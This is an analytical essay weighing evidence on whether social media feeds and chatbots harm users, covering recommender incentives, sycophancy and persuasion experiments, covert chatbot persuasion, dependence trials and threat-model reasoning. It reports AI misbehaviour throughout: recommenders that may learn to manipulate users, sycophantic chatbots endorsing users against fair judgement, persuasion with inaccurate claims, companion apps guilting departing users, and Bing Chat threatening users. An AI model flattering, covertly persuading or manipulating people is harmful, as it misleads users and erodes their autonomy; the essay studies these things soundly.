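The evidence supports the lesson about proxies. A writer on AI risk can cite studies of real users to say that ranking by engagement has shown people political posts they would rather not see, though the effect is modest and the evidence comes from a single platform that has had two names. The evidence doesn't justify saying that recommendation algorithms have learned to manipulate people. That remains a reasonable hypothesis with support from simulations, and no one has yet shown that it is false.

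The general case that AI systems may be misaligned doesn't depend on either lesson, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and OpenAI's boat-racing program already support it without evidence from social media. The worry about manipulation doesn't depend on social media feeds either. Krueger and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise whenever developers train a system on human feedback, because one way to get better feedback is to change the person who gives it. Researchers don't control how YouTube trains its algorithm, but they can test this argument on systems whose training they do control.

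If Russell's claim were true, it would still add to the argument about incentives, which shows only what a system might learn. We would have a case where a system on a real platform had actually learned this behavior, from real people and without its designers noticing. Anyone who says this has already happened to billions of people needs such a case. Without one, we should be less sure how often systems act on these incentives outside simulations. If a platform ran a good test and found that a recommender with plenty of data and a long horizon never gave up immediate clicks to change its users, that would be some evidence against the wider worry.

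A null result today would be weaker evidence about future systems. In the worked example, manipulation becomes the better strategy when a system plans far enough ahead and its attempts to change people succeed often enough. Both the planning horizon and the success rate are likely to increase as AI improves. On the simulated news site, the outer layer of training increased the changes in users only for recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, and it reduced those changes for less accurate ones.

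## Do chatbots cause the harms attributed to social media?

Many people who distrust social media feeds expect chatbots to do more of the same damage. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (2026), Brady and Finkel, who study political division at Northwestern University, call chatbots "a more potent version" of the problems of social media. Other writers expect chatbots to undo those problems. Researchers have begun to run experiments on chatbots themselves, so neither side has to rely on the comparison with social media. They have run large experiments on persuasion and sycophancy, but the studies of dependence are smaller or weaker and provide little evidence about the heaviest users.

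### Do chatbots confirm what each user already thinks?

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026), John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* argues that chatbots push people towards moderate views and expert opinion. He opens the column, in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), by contrasting media that let almost anyone publish, such as the printing press and TikTok, with radio and television, where high barriers to entry favoured elites and experts. He thinks chatbots belong with radio and television. One reason, according to MediaCat UK, is that chatbots rely heavily on sources such as Wikipedia, so their default answers stay close to the political consensus. If so, millions of people who ask the same few models will get much the same answer, whatever their politics.

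Burn-Murdoch tested the idea with survey data on the policy preferences and beliefs of tens of thousands of people, and reported that every chatbot he tried nudged people away from the most extreme positions. But according to a reply in UnHerd, language models, not people, played the users in these conversations. He then averaged each simulated user's opinion with the chatbot's answer, weighting the opinion 80% and the answer 20%.

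That formula assumes most of the result. Suppose a user's opinion sits at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the chatbot's answer sits at 6. The formula puts the user's new opinion at 8.4, and it always moves users towards the centre when the answer is more moderate than they are. The exercise is some evidence that chatbots give moderate answers to people with extreme views, but it can't show that the answers change anyone's mind. The UnHerd reply also criticises Burn-Murdoch for ignoring sycophancy, which could leave users more convinced of what they already thought.

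The best-known evidence on sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They put requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour to 11 language models, which endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which readers had voted against the writer, and on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

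They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of these, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply about it. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The researchers had set it up either to affirm users about as often as leading commercial models do or to be less flattering. People who talked to the more sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among people who imagined a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues also report, in an earlier version of the paper, that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the explanation.

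These are good experiments, but they measured people's intentions right after a conversation, not whether anyone apologised. Every participant also received a reply or talked to a chatbot, so the experiments can show that flattering advice is worse than frank advice, but not that people who consult an ordinary chatbot end up worse off than people who consult nobody.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who talked to a chatbot before making a decision with people who decided alone. The 1,500 participants first said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together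 than people with opposite leanings who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

An example shows how both studies can be right. Suppose Ann and Ben are each deciding how much of $100 to give to a stranger. Ann leans towards $20 and Ben towards $60, and each moves halfway towards the amount an adviser suggests. An impartial adviser suggests $40 to both. A flattering adviser shifts its suggestion towards the amount each person already favours, so it suggests $35 to Ann and $45 to Ben.

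| Adviser | Ann gives | Ben gives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $60.00 | $40 |
| Impartial | $30.00 | $50.00 | $20 |
| Flattering | $27.50 | $52.50 | $25 |

Flattery leaves Ann and Ben further apart than impartial advice would, which is the kind of comparison Cheng and colleagues made. A flattering adviser still brings them closer than no advice would, because it also gives them some information. It would drive them further apart than they began only if it went beyond what they already thought, for instance by suggesting $10 to Ann. That may well happen in personal quarrels, when someone who half suspects they behaved badly asks a chatbot and gets the answer that they did nothing wrong.

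Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to flatter more. It brought people together less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it still didn't push them apart. The decisions in the study were mostly ones that people have little reason to feel strongly about, so the result may not hold for decisions about marriage or religion.

The same distinction matters for politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. The topics were gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Chatbots that the researchers had made sycophantic left people with more extreme attitudes and more overconfidence. Conlon and Schwardmann, who review the study, say that standard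 models had no effect on people's attitudes. This is evidence that sycophancy could harden political opinions, but that the models people were using did not do so in one conversation.

People could still build echo chambers by choosing a chatbot that shares their politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots, two of them openly political, and finds that new models on conservative social media sites are dividing the market. Choosing a chatbot this way would be more like choosing a newspaper than being in Pariser's filter bubble, since the user would know about the slant.

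### What happens when a language model ranks the feed?

Language models can also do the job of a recommendation algorithm. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave three models the viewing histories of real YouTube users and had the models reorder YouTube's recommendations to suit each user. The researchers focused on users with right-leaning histories.

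A video that matched the viewer's politics had a 50% chance of ranking above one that didn't in YouTube's order, compared with 59% to 71% in the models' orders. Two of the three models also raised the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video outranked another video from 48% to just over 60%. When the researchers told the models to offer more variety and demote such videos, that chance fell to between 24% and 43%, and the lists still matched the viewers' interests at least as well as YouTube's did.

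No one watched the videos on these lists, so the study measures what a system would show people, not how it would affect them. The software that labelled videos as conspiratorial or extreme was also wrong about almost four in ten of those it flagged. An older technique, which ranks videos by how similar their text is to what the viewer has watched, produced the same narrowing. The cause therefore seems to be the instruction to match a person's history, which a company can change, more than anything peculiar to language models.

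### Can AI change people's minds?

The evidence that AI can persuade people is much stronger than the evidence that social media feeds do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

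The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. It also beat, by 4.6 points, debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI still won by 4.1 points after debaters had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short, slow messages, it did no better than the debaters who had practised. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An AI can persuade in this way without special insight into a person's weaknesses,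 but people who can't tell which claims are false are poorly protected against it.

AI also outperformed professional fundraisers in another experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Among people whom the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about giving.

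### Does a chatbot shift opinions without people noticing?

Participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to discuss a political question for money. Social media, by contrast, is said to change users' views slowly, without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could do the same.

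The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each user's view.

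Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert chatbot had few chances to discuss basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because it comes up naturally when people discuss jobs, money or AI, yet after five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. They then added an economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% had seen a mention, but the subject had come up in only 3.4% of conversations. Other subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer chances, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration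 in 0.3%.

The rarity of the arguments doesn't fully explain why the covert conversations had less effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive the arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, far below that of the open conversation. Sentences naming basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and such brief mentions are easy to ignore.

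Together, the two experiments show that AI can persuade people very well when they sit down to discuss a subject, but that it had little effect when it had to wait for an opening and stay inconspicuous. Comparing chatbots with feeds would have led us to expect a larger effect. Switching on X's algorithmic feed moved a different set of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, more than three times the covert chatbot's effect. A feed can show people political posts they never asked for, but a chatbot that keeps bringing up basic income will soon seem odd.

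Comparing 1 point with 21 exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward. If that effect faded as much as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 3 of the 21 points would remain within a year. The confidence interval for the covert chatbot's effect includes 3 points.

People with the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might change more minds but lose more customers.

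Velez and colleagues tested a scenario in which a company gives its chatbot a secret instruction. Russell worries about a system that learns to change people because doing so raises its score, but nothing in this experiment rewarded the chatbot for changing anyone. The chatbot also argued against each user's opinion, so the result is little evidence of what happens when a chatbot agrees with a user for eight weeks. A company could also do more than give an instruction, by training a model to be persuasive or slanting its answers on many subjects at once. A shift of one point, if it is real, could decide a close election.

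### Do people become dependent on chatbots?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised trial, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person got one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice).

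People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. This result is the closest to the claims about social media, but participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a time, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Dependence was also low overall, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after a week of use, and most participants spent only a few minutes a day with the chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

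Fang and colleagues' randomised comparisons had unexpected results. People who used the expressive voice were less dependent than people who used text, and people assigned personal topics were less dependent than people who chose their own. However, these results adjust for time spent, and the expressive voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If longer conversations cause dependence, the adjustment leaves out some of the expressive voice's harm.

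Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no overall difference in loneliness or social health between the groups. Four weeks after the trial, they asked who had carried on. Of the people who answered, 62% had kept playing the games and 22% had kept talking to Replika.

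This is a useful test of the idea that companion chatbots hook anyone who tries them, but it's weaker evidence about the people who seek them out. A study that paid random adults to visit a casino for three weeks would probably also find few gambling addicts.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to studying the users people worry about, because it surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. It reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The researchers tried to reach the same users about a year later, but only 439 replied. Nobody assigned these people to use a companion, so the survey can't establish that it made them unhappier. About a quarter of those who replied had stopped using chatbots altogether, so many users can evidently give them up, though those who didn't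 reply may have been different.

Some companies design companions to keep people talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. The tactics increased engagement, which is good evidence that design can increase use, but not that users develop cravings or lose control. The trials so far are too short, or their participants' use too light, to show how often either happens.

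### What can reports of delusions and deaths establish?

Cheng and colleagues mention cases that link sycophantic AI to delusions, self-harm and suicide. Language Log contrasts Burn-Murdoch's optimism with an article by Marlynn Wei on "AI psychosis". The parents' accounts that senators heard are the same kind of evidence.

A chat log preserves both sides of a conversation, so a doctor or a court can see whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion or failed to respond to talk of suicide. It's usually much harder to reconstruct what a feed showed someone. One bad log is enough to show that a safeguard failed, which gives the company reason to fix it without waiting for statistics.

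The cases can't show how often this happens, or whether chatbots have made delusions and suicides more common. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's weekly users in 2026 at a billion. If one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, 100,000 of those users would have one even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many of them would have talked to it about their beliefs. Journalists could find hundreds of disturbing chat logs whether or not ChatGPT contributed to the episodes.

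But if chatbots caused one extra episode for every 100,000 users, 10,000 more people would become ill among a billion users. That effect is too rare for an experiment to detect, but researchers could look for it in health records. For instance, they could compare records from the months before and after a company made its chatbot less sycophantic.

There is also a theoretical argument. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a user suggests a hunch, the chatbot agrees, and the user comes back with a bolder version. In the model, even a perfectly rational person can spiral into a delusion. In Conlon and Schwardmann's more hopeful model, people who expect flattery discount it. Experiments are needed to show how far real people do this. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the views of less frequent AI users converged less after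 they talked to the chatbot, which may mean that these users were worse at discounting flattery. Someone in the early stages of psychosis might be worse still, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

### Why are feeds a poor guide to chatbots?

Chatbots differ from feeds in ways that could make each harm either smaller or larger.

| How chatbots differ | Why the harm could be smaller | Why the harm could be larger |
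|---|---|---|
| They hold conversations | Users choose the subject, and few choose politics | A chatbot can answer every objection a user raises |
| They adapt to one person | They can correct a particular misunderstanding | They can flatter each user in private |
| They generate content | They can give a mainstream answer on any subject | They can supply arguments for a belief nobody else holds |
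| Users often pay by subscription | Longer conversations cost the company money without bringing in more | A companion app loses income when users lose interest |
| They have no audience of peers | Nobody rewards outrage with likes | Nobody else is there to disagree |

Two of the better-supported explanations for harm from social media don't apply to private conversations with a chatbot, because those have no audience. Brady and Finkel point out that users who get likes for expressing outrage learn to express more of it. The economists who studied Facebook's arrival at colleges thought that students felt worse because they compared themselves with their classmates. A teenager talking to a chatbot doesn't see her classmates' photographs, though she may also be spending less time with her classmates.

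Chatbot companies are starting to earn money more like social media companies do. OpenAI began showing advertisements to free ChatGPT users in early 2026, and within six weeks the advertisements were earning money at a rate of more than $100 million a year. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that this misses the point, because a company that depends on advertising will gradually design its product to keep people talking, and flattery keeps people talking.

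Their prediction is plausible, but they support it with the history of social media, and they treat the claim that engagement algorithms polarised Americans as more settled than it is. The evidence on whether users want sycophantic chatbots is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But when Conlon and Schwardmann made an already sycophantic chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and enjoyed it less. People may already get about as much flattery as they like, in which case a company would gain little by adding more. Neither study followed users for long enough to see which chatbot they kept using.

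As advertising spreads, outsiders can check whether Brady and Finkel are right. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. Repeating the test every few months on the free and paid versions of each chatbot would show whether the ones with advertisements were becoming more sycophantic.

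## How should a threat model use disputed evidence?

In 2021 Shah, the AI safety researcher who had found little behind Vendrov and Nixon's links, reviewed the widely read arguments for worrying about recommender systems and found none of them convincing. One was Tristan Harris's interview with 80,000 Hours. The host pointed out that WhatsApp has bad effects even though it has no advertisements or recommender system, which suggests that recommender systems may not be the cause. By Shah's account, Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and said it was causing mass lynchings, as though that supported his argument. Harris also treated the companies' product changes as proof that the critics had been right. Shah thought the companies might just as well have given in to public pressure, whether or not the problem was serious.

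### Is a plausible theory enough?

In the replies, people argued about whether to believe theories that sound right but lack data. One commenter was extremely uncertain but found some of these theories plausible enough to believe unless data contradicted them. Another saw an obvious reason for concern in the billions that companies invest in training systems to keep people on their platforms for as long as possible. Shah replied that such reasoning is enough to raise a hypothesis but not to conclude that the harm is probably real. Shah expects an armchair theory to do only slightly better than chance on a question as complicated as how a technology affects billions of people, and would let even medium-quality data override it.

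This low opinion of theories is well supported. Most of the researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would polarize people. Theories about feeds also tend to come in opposed pairs. A feed that hides political opponents might make people extreme because nobody contradicts them, and a feed that shows opponents at their worst might make people extreme because it angers them. Both theories sound right, but they call for opposite changes to the feed.

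The commenters have a case too. Somebody has to decide what to build or regulate before the data are available, and a person who believes nothing until then will in practice act as if there were no harm. The data are also missing partly because the companies keep them private. And a theory about incentives is better than a guess when a company's engineers keep testing which version of a feed holds people longest, since that much effort will probably get people to use the feed for longer. But the incentive gives us much less reason to expect that the extra time makes people extreme, lonely or ill.

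The two sides made similar practical recommendations. Shah objected mainly to people's confidence and wanted them to find out whether the problem was real, leaning towards worry only if that proved impossible or too expensive. The first commenter, who had talked of raising awareness, agreed that people should investigate. But anyone building a threat model needs an estimate before the research is finished.

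### From a disputed claim to an estimate

An author who wants to use a disputed claim about social media can take it through six steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that a study could contradict it.
2. Divide it into causal links and say which link each study supports.
3. Grade the evidence for each link.
4. Delete the claim and see whether the conclusion still stands.
5. Look for direct evidence about AI, and prefer it.
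6. Name the finding that would change the estimate.

Even prominent scientific bodies get the early steps wrong. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, examined what the American Psychological Association (APA), the National Academies and the US Surgeon General had published about social media and teenagers. Of the 355 papers on social media that these bodies cited, 82% did not single out a platform. The APA often wrote of "harms" without saying which. The claim that social media harms teenagers in some way is too vague for any study to contradict, unlike the claim that Instagram's endless feed makes at least one in fifty users aged 13 to 15 lose control of their use.

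The association also wrote that infinite scroll is particularly risky for young people because they are less able than adults to stop. The paper it cited was about how self-control develops in Mexican-American teenagers and how hostile parents, violent neighbourhoods and discrimination affect it. The paper reached no conclusions about social media and did not compare teenagers with adults. Przybylski is a party to the dispute over teenagers, and the National Academies' report, which comes out best in this comparison, is also the closest to his own view, but readers can check the citation without relying on him.

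Dividing a claim into links makes such gaps easier to see and shows which links new research bears on. In the forum exchange, Shah listed five assumptions behind the first commenter's fears about AI propaganda, including that AI would be very good at persuasion and that AI built to fight propaganda would fail or never exist. Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown that AI can out-argue champion debaters. This strongly supports the assumption about persuasion but doesn't change the support for the one about defences.

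Suppose an author claims that companion apps will make many users dependent and unhappy because the companies profit from long conversations. The evidence on chatbots looks like this:

| Link | Best evidence | How strong? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies design the apps to keep people talking | An audit in which five of six apps answered goodbyes with guilt or similar tactics | Good |
| The design makes people talk for longer | The same audit, which found that the tactics increased engagement | Fairly good |
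| Longer use makes people lose control | The MIT and OpenAI trial, in which people who talked for longer became more dependent but chose for themselves how long to talk | Weak |
| Losing control makes people worse off | A survey that linked companionship on Character.AI to lower well-being | Weak, and about companionship in general |

The best social media evidence, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's estimate of self-control problems, belongs in the third row. It doesn't support the fourth row, which is the weakest part of the argument. An author who deletes the estimate therefore loses part of the argument and still has to prove the fourth row.

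### Grading the evidence

Counting citations is a poor way to grade evidence. Only 59 of the 355 papers (17%) used methods that could plausibly show causation, according to Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski. The three bodies relied on similar kinds of research but gave different advice. Of the 617 journal articles they cited between them, only four appeared in all three reference lists. A long list of sources may therefore mainly show which part of a large literature someone happened to read.

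A threat model should also grade the strength of null results. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, find that randomised trials have produced fairly consistent results on how platform design changes what people see, but weak or conflicting results on how it changes what people think. The paper, whose authors include Orben and Narayanan, warns against reading too much into the weak effects, because trials on individuals can miss changes that reach everyone, and quitting a platform for a few weeks may not undo the effects of years of use, just as a week away from a language-learning app would not make users forget the language.

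These are good reasons to give null trials less weight when the claim is about a whole society or many years of use, but they don't justify raising the estimate of harm, because a trial that can't detect an effect isn't evidence that the effect exists. Evidence of harm has to come from other studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to studies that compare places that took up the internet or social media at different times or to different degrees, and report a fairly consistent pattern of more hate crime, less trust and more polarisation. An author can cite those studies for a claim about social media or internet access, but like the German study of Facebook outages, they can't show how much the ranking algorithm contributed.

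It also matters who paid for a study and who controlled the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how car makers blamed drivers and pedestrians for accidents and tobacco companies concealed research for decades, and predicts similar behavior from technology companies. Researchers' reasons for entering a field can also bias its findings. Shah suspects that many people who study recommender systems took up the subject because of the bad arguments, so he doesn't defer to them when they conclude there is a problem.

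### Direct evidence and what would change the estimate

Many AI risk arguments no longer need the comparison with social media. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for governments that drew on more than 100 experts, reports robust evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity. For others, especially risks from future systems, the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. An author writing about cyberattacks can cite actual attacks instead of research on social media. Direct evidence can also correct the comparison, as when Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot moved opinions less than X's feed had led us to expect. The comparison is more useful for harms that would take years to appear, because modern chatbots have been in use for less than ten years.

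The lessons about method from social media research may apply to AI even where the findings don't. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) expect a wave of research on AI and young people, and argue that researchers should first identify and fix the recurring flaws in work on earlier technologies.

The last step is to say in advance what would change the estimate. For example, a companion app company could switch off the guilt-inducing goodbyes for a random half of its users and measure dependence in both halves six months later. If the users without those goodbyes talked to the app less but were just as dependent as the other half, the author should lower the estimate for the third link. If they were much less dependent, the author should raise it and would no longer need the evidence from social media.

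### A worked estimate

Suppose someone is deciding whether a chatbot needs a safeguard against a particular harm. The numbers here are invented. Before considering social media, they put the probability of the harm at 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4. The social media precedent, if sound, would triple those odds, because such a precedent is three times as likely to exist if the AI harm is coming as if it isn't. The odds would then be 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43.

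But the precedent has only a 40% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, assume that it tells us nothing and the probability stays at 0.20. The estimate is then:

0.4 × 0.43 + 0.6 × 0.20 ≈ 0.29

The harm would cause a loss of 10 units, and the safeguard would halve its probability. The safeguard would therefore prevent an expected loss of 5 units times the original probability of harm.

| How the author treats the precedent | Probability of harm | Expected loss prevented | Worth a cost of 0.9? | Worth a cost of 1.8? |
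|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0.20 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Gives it a 40% chance of being sound | 0.29 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Treats it as settled | 0.43 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes |

If the safeguard costs 0.9 units, it is worth having under every estimate, and the author can leave social media out of the argument. If it costs 1.8, it is worth having only under the estimate that treats the precedent as settled. The disputed claim therefore decides the matter only at the higher cost, although the evidence for it is the same at both. To justify the higher cost, the author needs to be at least 70% sure that the precedent is sound.

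The value of further research can be calculated from the same numbers. If the safeguard costs 0.9 units, a study that settled whether the precedent was sound would be worth nothing to this decision, because adopting the safeguard would be the right choice either way. If the safeguard costs 1.8 units, the study would have a 40% chance of leading to its adoption, with a net benefit of 0.34 units, so the study would be worth up to about 0.14 units.

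Deleting the precedent is different from disproving it. If good research found that feeds designed to hold attention had harmed hardly anyone in twenty years, that would be a reason to worry less about chatbots designed the same way. If that finding halved the odds to 1 to 8, the probability would fall to 0.11, and the safeguard would prevent a loss of only about 0.6 units, which is less than even its lower price. An author who raises the estimate because feeds did harm should be ready to lower it if it turns out they didn't.

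An author can also easily count the precedent twice. Someone who has spent years reading about teenagers and Instagram may already have that in mind when choosing the starting probability of 0.20. Listing several precedents can also count the same evidence more than once. If echo chambers, radicalisation and addiction each tripled the odds, the probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.87. But an author can't treat the three claims as independent, because they concern the same platforms and business model and often come from the same critics.

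Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this whole approach in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as writing that estimating the probability of AGI risk "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. That is a fair objection to anyone who presents 0.29 as a discovery, but the calculation can still help people who don't trust the exact figure. The cheaper safeguard is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.18, and the more expensive one if it is above 0.36. People who can't agree on a number may still agree on whether it is above or below each threshold. A company that declines to estimate anything still has to decide which safeguards to adopt, but without seeing how that decision depends on the probability.

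### Acting before the evidence arrives

AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

People often resolve the dilemma by deciding whether harm or safety has to be proven. The National Academies found too little evidence to say that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, and the Surgeon General found too little to call it sufficiently safe. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski's comparison shows that both statements can be true. The Academies warned against going beyond the data, while the Surgeon General wanted to limit children's access further.

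The same thing has happened with AI. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers acted without the evidence Lofgren had asked for. Their tests did not prove her wrong, because failing to rule out a harm is not evidence that it will happen.

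Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence favours some risks over others. Harms that are easy to measure or have happened before produce evidence sooner, and companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Past success can also mislead. Nine successful launches of the space shuttle Challenger made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings before the tenth.

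Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules, like a requirement to print nutrition facts, govern how developers go about it. They might require developers to register the largest models, report serious incidents and have outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

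This distinction works well for social media. Tufekci's suspicions in 2018 were reason enough to make Google share data with researchers, but not to restrict YouTube's recommendations. Casper and colleagues are less convincing about the burden on companies. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, which may be right, but registration is one of 15 measures on their list, and outside assessments and regular monitoring reports take more work than filling in a form. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, but that doesn't help a smaller company that has made no such promise.

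They also print old statements by people who doubted the dangers of tobacco and climate change beside a recent one about AI regulation, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is a good reason to ask who is speaking. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, calls for more evidence, and five of its 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. But the resemblance doesn't make the risk real. People who doubted that WiFi damages health also asked for evidence, and they were right. People choose tobacco as a precedent because the doubters turned out to be wrong, so it needs the same checks as a claim about Facebook.

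Bommasani and colleagues ask for less than this comparison suggests. They want strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, and they too support incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in either. The two groups seem to disagree more about who should have to produce evidence than about its value.

### Can the evidence arrive sooner?

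*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, who died by suicide in 2017 at age 14. A London coroner's inquest attributed her death to depression and the negative effects of online content, while scientists were still debating whether and how digital technologies do harm. According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, the two researchers blame a cycle in which companies leave safety research to outsiders who lack the money and data to produce good causal evidence in time. Governments then struggle to regulate, which gives companies even less reason to pay for the research.

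One proposed standard is "minimum viable evidence". A panel, perhaps of experts or affected people, would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing remedies. Those tests would run alongside research into the harm. If a company obstructed research and kept its own safety tests secret, less evidence would be enough.

Requiring less evidence to test a remedy is a sensible penalty for a company that keeps its data secret, provided nobody mistakes the lower standard for evidence of harm. A company may hide its data because they look bad, but it may also be protecting them from competitors, so its secrecy can justify a test without much changing the probability of harm in a threat model. Orben and Matias ask for a lower standard only for tests, and a mistaken test would usually do much less harm than a mistaken ban.

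They also want registries where the public can report harms, as people already do with polluted waterways. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes public participation as a warning system. A hundred similar complaints about a chatbot are a reason to investigate, but, like the reports of delusions, they can't be used to estimate the probability that a threat model needs.

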